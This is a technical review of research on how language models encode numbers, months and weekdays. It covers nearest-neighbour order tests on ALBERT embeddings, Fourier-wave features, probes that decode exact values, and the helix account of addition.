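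Another possibility is that a number passed if it was on the list of either adjacent number. (A rule that 17 passes if its own list contains 16 or 18 would give much the same results.) A second oddity in the results fits this reading. The group from 100 to 262 has 115 members and a score of 1.0 at k = 5, but its smallest and largest members each have only one adjacent number. If a number had to be on both lists, at most 113 of the 115 could pass, for a score of 0.98. So unless the score is rounded to one decimal place, the program either left out the two end members or passed them if they were on one list. However, Khatir and colleagues describe the strictest setting as one in which a number lies between the two adjacent ones, which matches a rule requiring both lists.

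The two readings lead to different conclusions for some groups. Under the either-list rule, unordered sets of six would score 1.0 at k = 5, and unordered sets of four would do so at k = 3, so those two columns would be poor evidence of fine order. The k = 1 column would be the informative one. Unordered sets of three score 0.58 in that column. The years and the numbers from 0 to 100 score higher than that, but the numbers from 300 to 400 score only 0.42. The evidence for order therefore holds under both readings for the years and, a little less securely, for the numbers up to 100. For the numbers from 300 to 400, it depends on which rule the program used.

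This should be easy to check by rerunning the test. Khatir and Reddy used two versions of ALBERT, albert-base-v2 and albert-xxlarge-v2, and both are free to download. A rerun would need only the embedding table and a stated rule for handling missing numbers and numbers at the ends of the range.

### Number lines along principal components

A second study of ALBERT, *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024), plots number vectors along their principal components instead of listing neighbours. Principal components are the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and they are calculated without using the numbers' values. If the numbers appear in order, it is therefore not because someone searched for a direction that orders them.

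Wennberg and Henter examined eight ALBERT models: four sizes, each with two lengths of training. They first plotted the 42 vectors for the numerals 0 to 20 and the words "zero" to "twenty" along the first two principal components. The numerals formed one elongated cluster and the words another. Values mostly increased in the same direction along both clusters, so each resembled a number line, and the two lines were roughly parallel.

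The numbers above ten bunched together. Zero had an odd position, both as a numeral and as a word, and so did twenty.

The parallel lines in the ALBERT plots suggest that the model links 7 with "seven", which older vectors did not do reliably. Naik and colleagues tested whether a numeral was nearer to its own word than to the next closest number word (3 to "three" rather than "four"). Their models scored between 48% and 59%, where chance is about 50%. The plots show only two of ALBERT's many dimensions, so they don't prove that it would do better on this test.

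The plot of the numbers up to 100, without the words, is shaped like a horseshoe. The numbers run along it roughly in order and get closer together as they grow, especially in the largest model. A horseshoe is typical when order is mainly local, meaning that the vectors are similar for close numbers and about equally dissimilar for distant ones. It therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a second property of numbers besides size. In the simplest such case, the first component is roughly cos(πx/n) for the number x out of n, and the second is roughly cos(2πx/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on a parabola.

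Numbers ending in zero fit the curve less neatly and lie nearer the middle of the plot, as do 25, 75 and numbers with many factors of two. Of these, 100 stands out most. This may also explain why twenty looks out of place in the first plot.

A single displaced number could cause three failures in a neighbour test. If 50 were far enough from 49 and 51, it would be missing from their lists and they would be missing from its list. If this happened to every multiple of ten from 10 to 90, 27 numbers could fail. But the score of 0.89 at k = 3 means only about 11 failures, including the two end numbers, if the group has all 101 numbers and the both-lists rule applies. On that reading, most round numbers are still close enough to their neighbours to pass.

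Wennberg and Henter applied the same method to words for large quantities and for ranks. "Hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" were in the right order along the first component in all eight models. Five words placed at random have a 1 in 60 chance of being in order, counting both directions, though the eight models are not independent trials. The gap between "hundred" and "thousand" was always the smallest, as on a logarithmic scale, since a thousand is ten times a hundred and each later number is a thousand times the one before. "First" to "seventh" were also in order in every model, but "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" were close together and often out of order.

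Longer training made no obvious difference to the ranks, which were already mostly in order in the models with less training. The results were broadly similar in all four sizes. This is good evidence that the order in ALBERT is not an accident of one training run, but it covers only one design.

### Removing the differences within groups

Embeddings can be ordered without the model using that order. In an experiment that bears on this, Khatir and colleagues gave every token in a group the same vector, the mean of the group's vectors. If the years form one group, for example, 1861 and 1865 become identical as input. The researchers then fine-tuned ALBERT base (trained it further for particular tasks) with these vectors and compared it with a model fine-tuned from the original embeddings.

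The tasks came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English comprehension tests, and from SQuAD, where the model answers a question by marking a passage of text. Of the 17 scores, 14 rose slightly and three fell. Accuracy on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 0.827 to 0.849. The largest drop, from 0.59 to 0.55, was on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Khatir and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks do not require the finer information in the embeddings. They report no spread across repeated runs, so the rises give no reason to think that averaging helps.

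The results reveal little about numbers because few of the questions depend on them. Whether a film review is positive doesn't depend on the year it mentions. In SQuAD, a model can often answer an "in what year" question by marking the only date near the right name, without any information about which year it is. A wrong number can decide the answer in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but Naik and colleagues cite earlier work in which failures of numerical reasoning caused only 4% of the best models' errors. Fine-tuning may also have undone part of the change, because if it updated the embeddings, tokens that began with the same vector could have moved apart again.

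A more informative experiment would ask questions such as whether 1861 or 1865 is earlier. If the two years had identical vectors and the embeddings were not trained further, the model could only guess, but this would show just that it needs to tell the years apart. Testing whether order matters would require keeping all the vectors distinct and changing only how they are arranged.

### Whether the result carries over to other models

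To compare models, Khatir and colleagues measured how many nearest neighbours a token has in common in two embedding tables:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|\text{top}_k^{A}(j)\cap \text{top}_k^{B}(j)|}{k}$$

The sum covers the n tokens that both vocabularies contain.

| Models | Shared tokens | k = 3 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and T5 11B | 20,603 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| ALBERT xxlarge and T5 3B | 12,307 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
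| ALBERT xxlarge and Llama 3 3B | 18,640 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B | 22,430 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 1B | 128,256 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

A score of 0.64 at k = 3 means that, on average, almost two of a token's three nearest neighbours are the same between models. Unrelated embeddings would score close to zero. The agreement is impressive for models with such different designs and training text, and Khatir and colleagues take it as a sign that their findings on ALBERT may generalize.

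For numbers, though, this is weak support, because integers below 1,000 make up at most about 5% of the tokens that Llama 3 and T5 share. Even if the two models had no neighbours in common for any of those integers, an average of 0.67 across the other tokens would still produce the overall 0.64. The comparison with Llama 2 can't include numbers such as 17, because Llama 2 splits every number into digits.

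Partial overlap may also be too little to preserve order. Suppose that numbers are typical tokens, and that 16 and 18 are among the three nearest neighbours of 17 in ALBERT. Given the overlap of 0.55 between ALBERT and Llama 3 3B, if each neighbour carried over independently, both would be among the three nearest in Llama 3 3B only about 30% of the time. High overlap would not guarantee order either, because two models can share neighbours that are out of order.

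In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes within three families, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. To compare local geometry, they approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, choosing weights that add up to 1 and bring the sum as close as possible to the vector. On an evenly spaced number line, 17 would be half of 16 plus half of 18. They then compared each token's weights between two models and found them very similar for most tokens.

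They also compared the overall layout, using the similarity between every pair in a sample of 20,000 tokens. The result depended on weight tying. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output matrices, the layout of the input embeddings correlated only weakly with that of other models in the family, while the output matrices agreed well. The overlap scores for Llama 3 70B and 1B fit this pattern, falling from 0.57 for the three nearest neighbours to 0.31 for the fifty nearest. A model's size may therefore change the overall layout of the numbers without much changing which ones are neighbours. It is reasonable to expect, though not certain, that a neighbour test would give similar results on different Llama 3 models.

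The most direct evidence on a GPT-type model is a few neighbour lists that Lee and colleagues published for a different purpose. They drew tokens at random from GPT-2 medium and listed some of each one's nearest neighbours. Three of the tokens were numbers.

| Token | First ten neighbours listed, in order |
|---|---|
| 56 | 57, 58, 54, 55, 59, 61, 66, 53, 46, 62 |
| 450 | 550, 850, 460, 475, 375, 430, 470, 425, 350, 650 |
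| 2018 | 2019, 2017, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2016, 2024, 2025, 2015, 2030 |

(The printed list for 56 begins with another 56, omitted here, which is probably the same number with or without a space in front.)

The year's neighbours are in the best order, as in ALBERT. The first two are the years just before and after it, so its list passes the test for local order at k = 2. For 56, the first neighbour is 57, but 55 is only fourth, so the list passes at k = 4. Most of 56's other neighbours are in the fifties or end in 6.

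Lee and colleagues printed 13 neighbours for 450. Every number on the list is a multiple of five, and the first two, 550 and 850, are 100 and 400 away. The vector for 450 seems to lie among round numbers rather than numbers of nearly the same size. Neither 449 nor 451 is listed, but this alone does not prove that the embeddings fail to keep adjacent numbers together, because GPT-2 lacks a token for some integers below 1,000 and the lists may not be complete.

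## Periodic patterns in number embeddings

The neighbour lists for 56 and 450 in GPT-2 medium suggest that numbers' input embeddings reflect their last digit and their remainder after division by 2 or 5, as well as their size. Researchers measure these periodic patterns with a Fourier transform. The patterns can keep adjacent numbers off each other's neighbour lists.

### The Fourier transform along the number index

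Suppose one writes down a single component of the embeddings for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999. A Fourier transform splits this series of 1,000 values into waves, each with its own period, and gives the strength of each wave. For all components at once, the transform that Fu and colleagues use amounts to

$$\sqrt{N}\,F_\nu = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\left[\cos(2\pi\nu n) - i\sin(2\pi\nu n)\right] e(n)$$

Here e(n) is the input embedding of the number n, N is how many numbers there are, and the frequency ν is one divided by the period. The factor in brackets, where i is the square root of −1, goes around a circle once per period as n increases. If the embeddings contain a pattern with the same period, the contributions from different numbers all point the same way and add up. Otherwise they mostly cancel.

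For a period of 2, the factor alternates between 1 and −1, so F is the sum of the even numbers' embeddings minus the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings, all divided by √N. If even and odd numbers had the same average vector, F would be zero. The power at a frequency is the squared length $\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2$, and a spike is a frequency with much more power than nearby frequencies.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, first reported such spikes for pretrained language models. They applied the Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL and found spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The number embeddings of other pretrained models had similar spikes.

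The period of 2.5, though not a whole number, is an overtone of the period of 5. A pattern that repeats every five numbers but isn't a smooth wave is a mixture of waves with periods 5 and 2.5. Similarly, any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a mixture of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. One would therefore expect the spikes if part of each embedding depended on the last digit.

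Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model uses these waves. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.74% accuracy, and then filtered waves out of the outputs of its layers. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward layers caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing the short waves from the attention layers caused errors smaller than 6. The model thus uses the long waves to approximate the answer and the short waves to get the exact number.

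Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on addition from random starting values, and it reached 53.95% accuracy. When they instead copied the number embeddings from the pretrained model and held them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. They credit the Fourier features in the pretrained embeddings, which don't appear in the embeddings of a GPT-2-XL trained only on addition. But the experiment replaced the whole embedding table, including any ordering by size, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from these features.

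### When waves outweigh order

A few small examples show how waves affect the neighbour lists. They are simple geometry and do not come from any of these studies.

Suppose the number n lies at position an on a line, so that a is the step between consecutive numbers. A second component is b for even numbers and −b for odd ones. The distance from n to n + 1 is then √(a² + 4b²), while the distance from n to n + 2 is just 2a, because both numbers are even or both are odd. So n + 2 is closer than n + 1 when

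$$a^2 + 4b^2 > 4a^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b > \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,a \approx 0.87a$$

Past this point, the two nearest neighbours of 17 are 15 and 19. At k = 2, every number fails the test for local order, although the numbers still lie in order along the line. At k = 4, all but the two end numbers pass until b exceeds 1.94a, when n + 4 also becomes closer to n than n + 1 is.

For a period of 10, replace the second component with a circle of radius 1 that the numbers go round once every ten steps. Consecutive numbers are 2 sin 18° ≈ 0.618 apart on the circle, and n and n + 10 are at the same point. So n + 10 is closer than n + 1 when

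$$100a^2 < a^2 + 0.382 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a < 0.062$$

With a = 0.05, the nearest neighbours of 500 are 490 and 510, followed by 499 and 501. With a = 0.02, the six nearest neighbours are the numbers 10, 20 and 30 away on either side, followed by 499 and 501.

More generally, a circle of radius r and period T adds 4r² sin²(πd/T) to the squared distance between numbers that are d apart. The table gives this amount for r = 1, or for b = 1 when the period is 2.

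| Period | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.62 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 3.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The waves with periods 2 and 2.5 work against local order because they place n further from n + 1 than from n + 2. Longer waves help at short range. A wave with period 10 places 17 closer to 18 than to 19. It cannot separate 17 from 27, but a wave with period 100 can.

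If the embeddings contain circles with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, all of radius r = 1, the squared distance from n is 9.38 to n + 1, 6.38 to n + 2 and 8 to n + 5. Adding a line makes n + 1 the nearest only if a, the step along the line between consecutive numbers, is greater than the radius of the circles.

The same sum applies to real embeddings. If one treats the numbers as a ring, with 0 following 999, the average squared distance between numbers d apart is

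$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\lVert e(n+d)-e(n)\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\nu} 4\sin^2(\pi\nu d)\,\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2$$

So the full spectrum, not just a spike, determines whether n + 1 or n + 10 is nearer to n on average. The effect of a spike depends on its power relative to the combined power of all the other frequencies.

### Spikes without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-Transformer language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older GloVe and FastText vectors. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes, presumably because round numbers are more common than their neighbours.

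They then asked whether the remainder of a number can be read from its embedding. They trained four kinds of model under controlled conditions, most with about 300 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. For each period T, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the remainder of n after division by T and tested it on numbers left out of the fitting. Their score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

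$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A kappa of 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The Transformer scored 96% for period 2 and 85% for period 10. The period 10 score means that the classifier got the last digit right about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, scored 95% and 78%. The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was at chance for every period, although its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the Transformer's.

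Their theorem explains how this can happen. The first half deals with embeddings that have no power at period T or its overtones. The numbers with each remainder then have the same average vector, and the theorem concludes that no linear probe can beat chance. (This is true of logistic regression, which they used, but slightly too strong in general. If three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd ones at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, yet a cut at 0 sorts four of the six correctly.)

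The second half says that the power can be as large as one likes while the best linear classifier barely beats chance. To prove it, they write n as r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T, and place the number on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

The power at period T and its overtones depends only on A. If B is tiny, numbers with the same remainder cluster together, and a classifier can separate the clusters. If B is larger than (T − 1)A, the remainders repeat in order from 0 to T − 1 along the line. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most T intervals, so it misclassifies most of the numbers.

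Two members of this family show that the readability of remainders has little to do with local order. With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, the position is r + 10m = n, which gives the ordinary number line, with perfect local order. By the theorem's bound, no linear classifier can identify the last digit of the numbers 0 to 999 with more than 10.9% accuracy. There is power at period 10, but it does not form a spike, because a straight line has power at every frequency. With B = 0.001 instead, a classifier can read every last digit, but the nearest neighbours of 17 are 7 and 27.

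In embeddings with many dimensions, the outcome depends on how much numbers with the same last digit differ in the directions that carry the wave. In the LSTM, those differences obscured the wave. Along the best direction, the LSTM's ratio of useful to distracting variation was about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's. Adding residual connections, which let information skip a layer, raised the LSTM's kappa to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10.

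### Changing the training text

To find out what in the text makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues altered the data and retrained the Transformer each time.

| Training text | Kappa for period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to each other | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible to each other | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
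| Each number visible only with words | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number drawn at random according to its overall frequency | chance |

The spikes remained after every one of these changes. In the last row, the numbers in the text are unrelated to the words and numbers around them, and only their overall frequencies are left, so frequency alone is enough to produce spikes. This makes neighbour lists harder to interpret, since 450 and 550 could be close partly because both are fairly common, whatever their values.

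Frequencies alone don't make remainders readable from the embeddings. The training data also has to include information about which words and which other numbers appear near each number, and both sources help. The optimizer matters too. With AdamW, the more usual choice, the Transformer's kappa for period 10 was 72.1 instead of 85.4.

Training on arithmetic can also produce periodic patterns. Fu and colleagues trained models only to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. These models developed spikes, and remainders for 2, 5 and 10 could be read almost perfectly. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the patterns varied with the optimizer and the random starting values, and the remainders were unreadable. With three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000, so the model has to compute a remainder. The periods also depend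 on the numeral system. When numbers were written in base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15.

In large pretrained models, the classifier is almost perfect for 2, 5 and 10, and some models go well beyond the last digit.

| Model | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | −9.4 | 36.9 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | −7.1 | 29.9 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
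| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 54.5 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

In the DeepSeek-V3 row, the remainders after division by 5, 7, 8 and 9 together determine any whole number below 2,520. Someone who could read all four without error would therefore know the exact value of every single-token number without any information about its size.

### Decoding the exact value

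Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried to read the entire number from its input embedding at once. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which all have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. Each model therefore has only one example of each number, so an ordinary classifier could never learn to recognise a number left out of its training data.

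Their probe gets around this by assuming that numbers follow waves:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{S})^{T}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})$$

S is a fixed table with the values of a set of sine and cosine waves at every integer. W_out turns each integer's wave values into a signature of 100 numbers, and W_in reduces the embedding x to 100 numbers. The probe's answer is the integer whose signature best matches the reduced embedding. Since every integer has wave values, the probe has signatures even for integers that weren't in its training data.

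They split the numbers into 20 parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on other parts. The probe had to choose among all 1,000 integers each time. For most models, it almost always chose the exact number, and it did better than ordinary linear probes. It scored zero on random vectors and on the real embeddings with shuffled labels, so its success comes from structure in the embeddings.

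OLMo 2 32B was the exception, with only a faint wave pattern in its number embeddings. The probe did poorly on it, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can evidently do arithmetic well without a strong wave pattern in its input embeddings.

In the other models, Kadlčík and colleagues looked for a link between badly decoded numbers and wrong answers. Numbers the probe misread were involved in 41% of addition errors in OLMo 2 13B, 39% in OLMo 2 1B and 1% in Llama 3 3B. These percentages mean little unless we know how often misread numbers appear in the addition problems overall.

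One can work this out for Llama 3 1B, because the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only one of these that could occur. It appears in 0.4% of the addition problems but 4.6% of the errors. Three of the misread numbers could occur in the subtractions, where they appear in 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors. The link therefore holds for addition but not for subtraction, at least in this model.

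They also adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers until the probe decoded them correctly. Errors on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is better evidence than the error counts, since only these embeddings changed, but it covers just four tokens in one small model.

### How similar the codes are across models

Many of the same researchers compared how different models encode numbers in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), again using the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of number embeddings, then checked how closely these similarities matched those in other models. Every pair of models matched more closely on numbers than on 1,000 random tokens they shared, though the Phi models matched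 the others less well.

They also ranked the waves in each model by strength. The same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, which makes the result look stronger, but the models still agree far more than chance would produce. If the pairwise similarities agree this well, a neighbour test should give roughly similar results across these families. The study left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

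The rest of their work concerns contextual representations. They built a stricter probe, in which each feature is a single wave with an adjustable frequency, strength and starting point. They tested it on numbers in real text, such as recipes and medical records, and it recovered the values of held-out numbers with more than 90% accuracy in most layers of six models. Accuracy was lowest in the first and last layers, where information about a number is spread thinly over many features that also carry other information. So the clean wave pattern appears mostly in the middle layers.

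More precise waves also went together with correct arithmetic. In Llama 3.2 3B, Štefánik and colleagues could decode the right result from the middle of the model far more often when the model went on to answer correctly. For problems that three models had got wrong, they pushed each model's internal vector towards the wave pattern of the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The method is not a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the right answer and the reported results use the push strength that worked best for each layer. But it shows that the later layers can use the wave pattern when it is present.

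### The helix

A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is one step. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models represent numbers in this way, with one line and several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

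The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, so B(a) has nine entries. The matrix C, fitted to the data, turns these nine entries into a vector of the model's full size.

They developed the helix from contextual representations, not raw input embeddings. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and started with the output of its first layer because earlier work had shown that this layer matters for numerical tasks.

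To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it an addition such as a′ + b, replaced the vector for a′ with one for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose.

| Vector put in place of the original | Largest rise in the score of a + b |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for a | 8.34 |
| Helix with nine values | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
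| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect of the real vector and did better than principal components, which are fitted to the data with fewer constraints. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect. Deleting the helix from the model's vectors did about as much damage as deleting the vectors. Tests on Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. These results are strong evidence that the models use something like a helix when they add.

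The helix described the vectors less completely on other tasks. Principal components did better when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, so the vectors must contain structure that the helix does not capture.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark substituted the helix at the input of GPT-J's first layer, where the vector is still the plain embedding, it worked much less well than one layer later. The first layer therefore helps form the helix, and GPT-J's input embeddings may not already form a good one.

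They also plotted distances between numbers after the first layer. For 0 to 99, the distances generally increased with the gap between the numbers, but also showed a conspicuous pattern that repeated every 10. For 0 to 9, the increase was nearly linear. The main direction of variation jumped at 100, so two-digit and three-digit numbers seem to occupy separate regions.

In the fit, the circles tended to be larger for longer periods, which favours local order. If, for example, the radius doubled from each period to the next, from 0.5 for period 2 to 4 for period 100, the table of distances above would give squared distances, ignoring the line, of 4.0 for n + 1, 6.1 for n + 10 and 9.4 for n + 2, so the adjacent number would be nearest. If all four circles had radius 1, the values would be 5.8, 0.4 and 5.0 respectively, and n + 10 would be by far the nearest. The same four periods can therefore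 give opposite results in a neighbour test, depending on the relative sizes of their circles.

### Exact codes and neighbour lists

A neighbour test can fail completely on a model that encodes every number exactly. For example, on the helix with a circle of radius 1, a period of 10 and a step of 0.02 per number, the positions of the numbers from 0 to 999 are all at least 0.2 apart, so one can recover every value as long as errors stay below 0.1. But n + 1 is never the nearest vector to n, and at k = 5 every number scores zero, except some near the ends of the range.

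The circle moves consecutive numbers farther apart, which makes this code more precise but also spoils local order. On a line alone with the same step, consecutive numbers would be 0.02 apart, and an error of just over 0.01 could turn 17 into 18. With the circle, they are about 0.62 apart. The closest pairs are now numbers that differ by 10, such as 17 and 27, and the code tolerates errors ten times as large.

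Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this tolerance is why models use circles. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 after the first layer, with an R² of 0.997. But adding numbers by adding their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the model itself.

A low topological ordering score is thus weak evidence that a model lacks numerical information. It shows only that something other than closeness in value, possibly periodic patterns, has more influence on the distance between embeddings. A high score gives more information about periodic patterns. In ALBERT, adjacent numbers are mostly among each other's nearest neighbours, so any short-period patterns in its embeddings must be weak compared with the differences that reflect numerical size.

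High probe accuracy also does not show that embeddings keep numbers next to their neighbours. The probe used by Kadlčík and colleagues can give a faint wave a large weight, whereas a distance counts every component at its actual size. Llama 3 embeddings could therefore be decoded almost perfectly but score poorly on ordering, or do well on both.

A tester can check whether waves cause a low score by looking at which numbers rank ahead of n + 1 as neighbours of n. If these are mostly n ± 2, n ± 5 or n ± 10, waves are probably the cause. If they are scattered, the embeddings may just be noisy.

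Subtracting from each vector the average vector for its last digit removes the waves, but it also removes real order. On a plain number line, it would move all the numbers from 10 to 19 to the same point, because the average position of numbers ending in 7 is higher than that of numbers ending in 6. To avoid this, one has to fit the gradual trend and the waves together, as in the helix, and subtract only the waves.

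The simplest check is to plot the average distance between number embeddings against the gap between the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark made a similar plot for GPT-J, using its representations after the first layer. Dips at gaps of 2, 5 and 10 would indicate periodic patterns, and the average distance at a gap of 1 would show whether those patterns outweigh numerical order. For Llama 3 or gpt-oss, this plot requires only the embedding table.

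## Months, sizes and other ordered words

Researchers have studied the order of months, weekdays and sizes mostly in contextual representations. The best-known result is that some models arrange weekdays and months in circles. That result comes from later layers, so it doesn't show whether March lies next to February and April in the embedding table.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles with a general search for shapes. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. The search had three steps:

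1. Group the dictionary directions that point in similar ways.
2. Run text through the model and rebuild its vectors from the directions in one group only.
3. Plot the rebuilt vectors along their principal components.

The researchers made 1,000 groups for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and inspected about half of them. One group held the weekdays, another the months and a third the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. They found the weekdays and months again in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. "Weekend" tokens lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

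The round plot of the years is surprising, because 1999 is not followed by 1900. Perhaps the years form a horseshoe whose ends nearly meet, as ALBERT's numbers do. If so, a round plot alone doesn't prove that a model treats a sequence as cyclic.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circles. They wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is".

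| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so Engels and colleagues ran the causal test on the other two models. They fitted a probe that maps the first five principal components of the vector for "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore contains most of the information about which day the prompt names.

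### Adding months as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round the circle, as the months' arrangement suggests.

Their evidence comes from copying part of a vector from one prompt to another. When they copied the part that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model had often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong. For questions such as "twenty months after October", copying into an addition prompt gave the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

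These results are compatible with the earlier causal test. Engels and colleagues changed the vector at the position of the month or weekday in the question, and Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at that position throughout the layers. But the model does the addition at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18, and a circle for the answer appears there only in layers 22 to 25. So the model can use the circle to identify the month in the question without using it to do the addition.

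To turn August into 8, the model also needs a starting point for the year, which a circle alone does not provide. The model could have a separate direction that runs from January to December, or have learned each month's number individually. Either kind of information might first appear after the input embeddings.

### Seven separate points

Engels and colleagues also tested whether positions between two days on the circle mean anything. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the vector towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

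Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts but doubt that they represent time. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3° around the circle, while adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved weekdays about as far as clock times did. The researchers also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the vector for Wednesday up to halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Pushing the vector equally far along a direction off the circle, which separates "early" from "late", changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

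When they instead moved the vector steadily round the circle in layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B and, more weakly, in GPT-2 XL. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate points arranged in a circle. This doesn't affect local order, which concerns only the points.

One of their checks is close to a neighbour test. They averaged the vectors for each weekday and looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages, measuring distance in all dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this route visited the days in calendar order in every layer from 2 to 28. There are 360 possible closed routes through seven points, so a random arrangement would give calendar order in any one layer about once in 360 times.

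The shortest route can follow the calendar even if local order fails, because some gaps may be much wider than others. The angles make such a failure unlikely for the weekdays. Adjacent days are between 44° and 60° apart, so days two steps apart are at least 88° apart. If all seven points are about equally far from the centre, every day passes at k = 2 within the plane of the circle.

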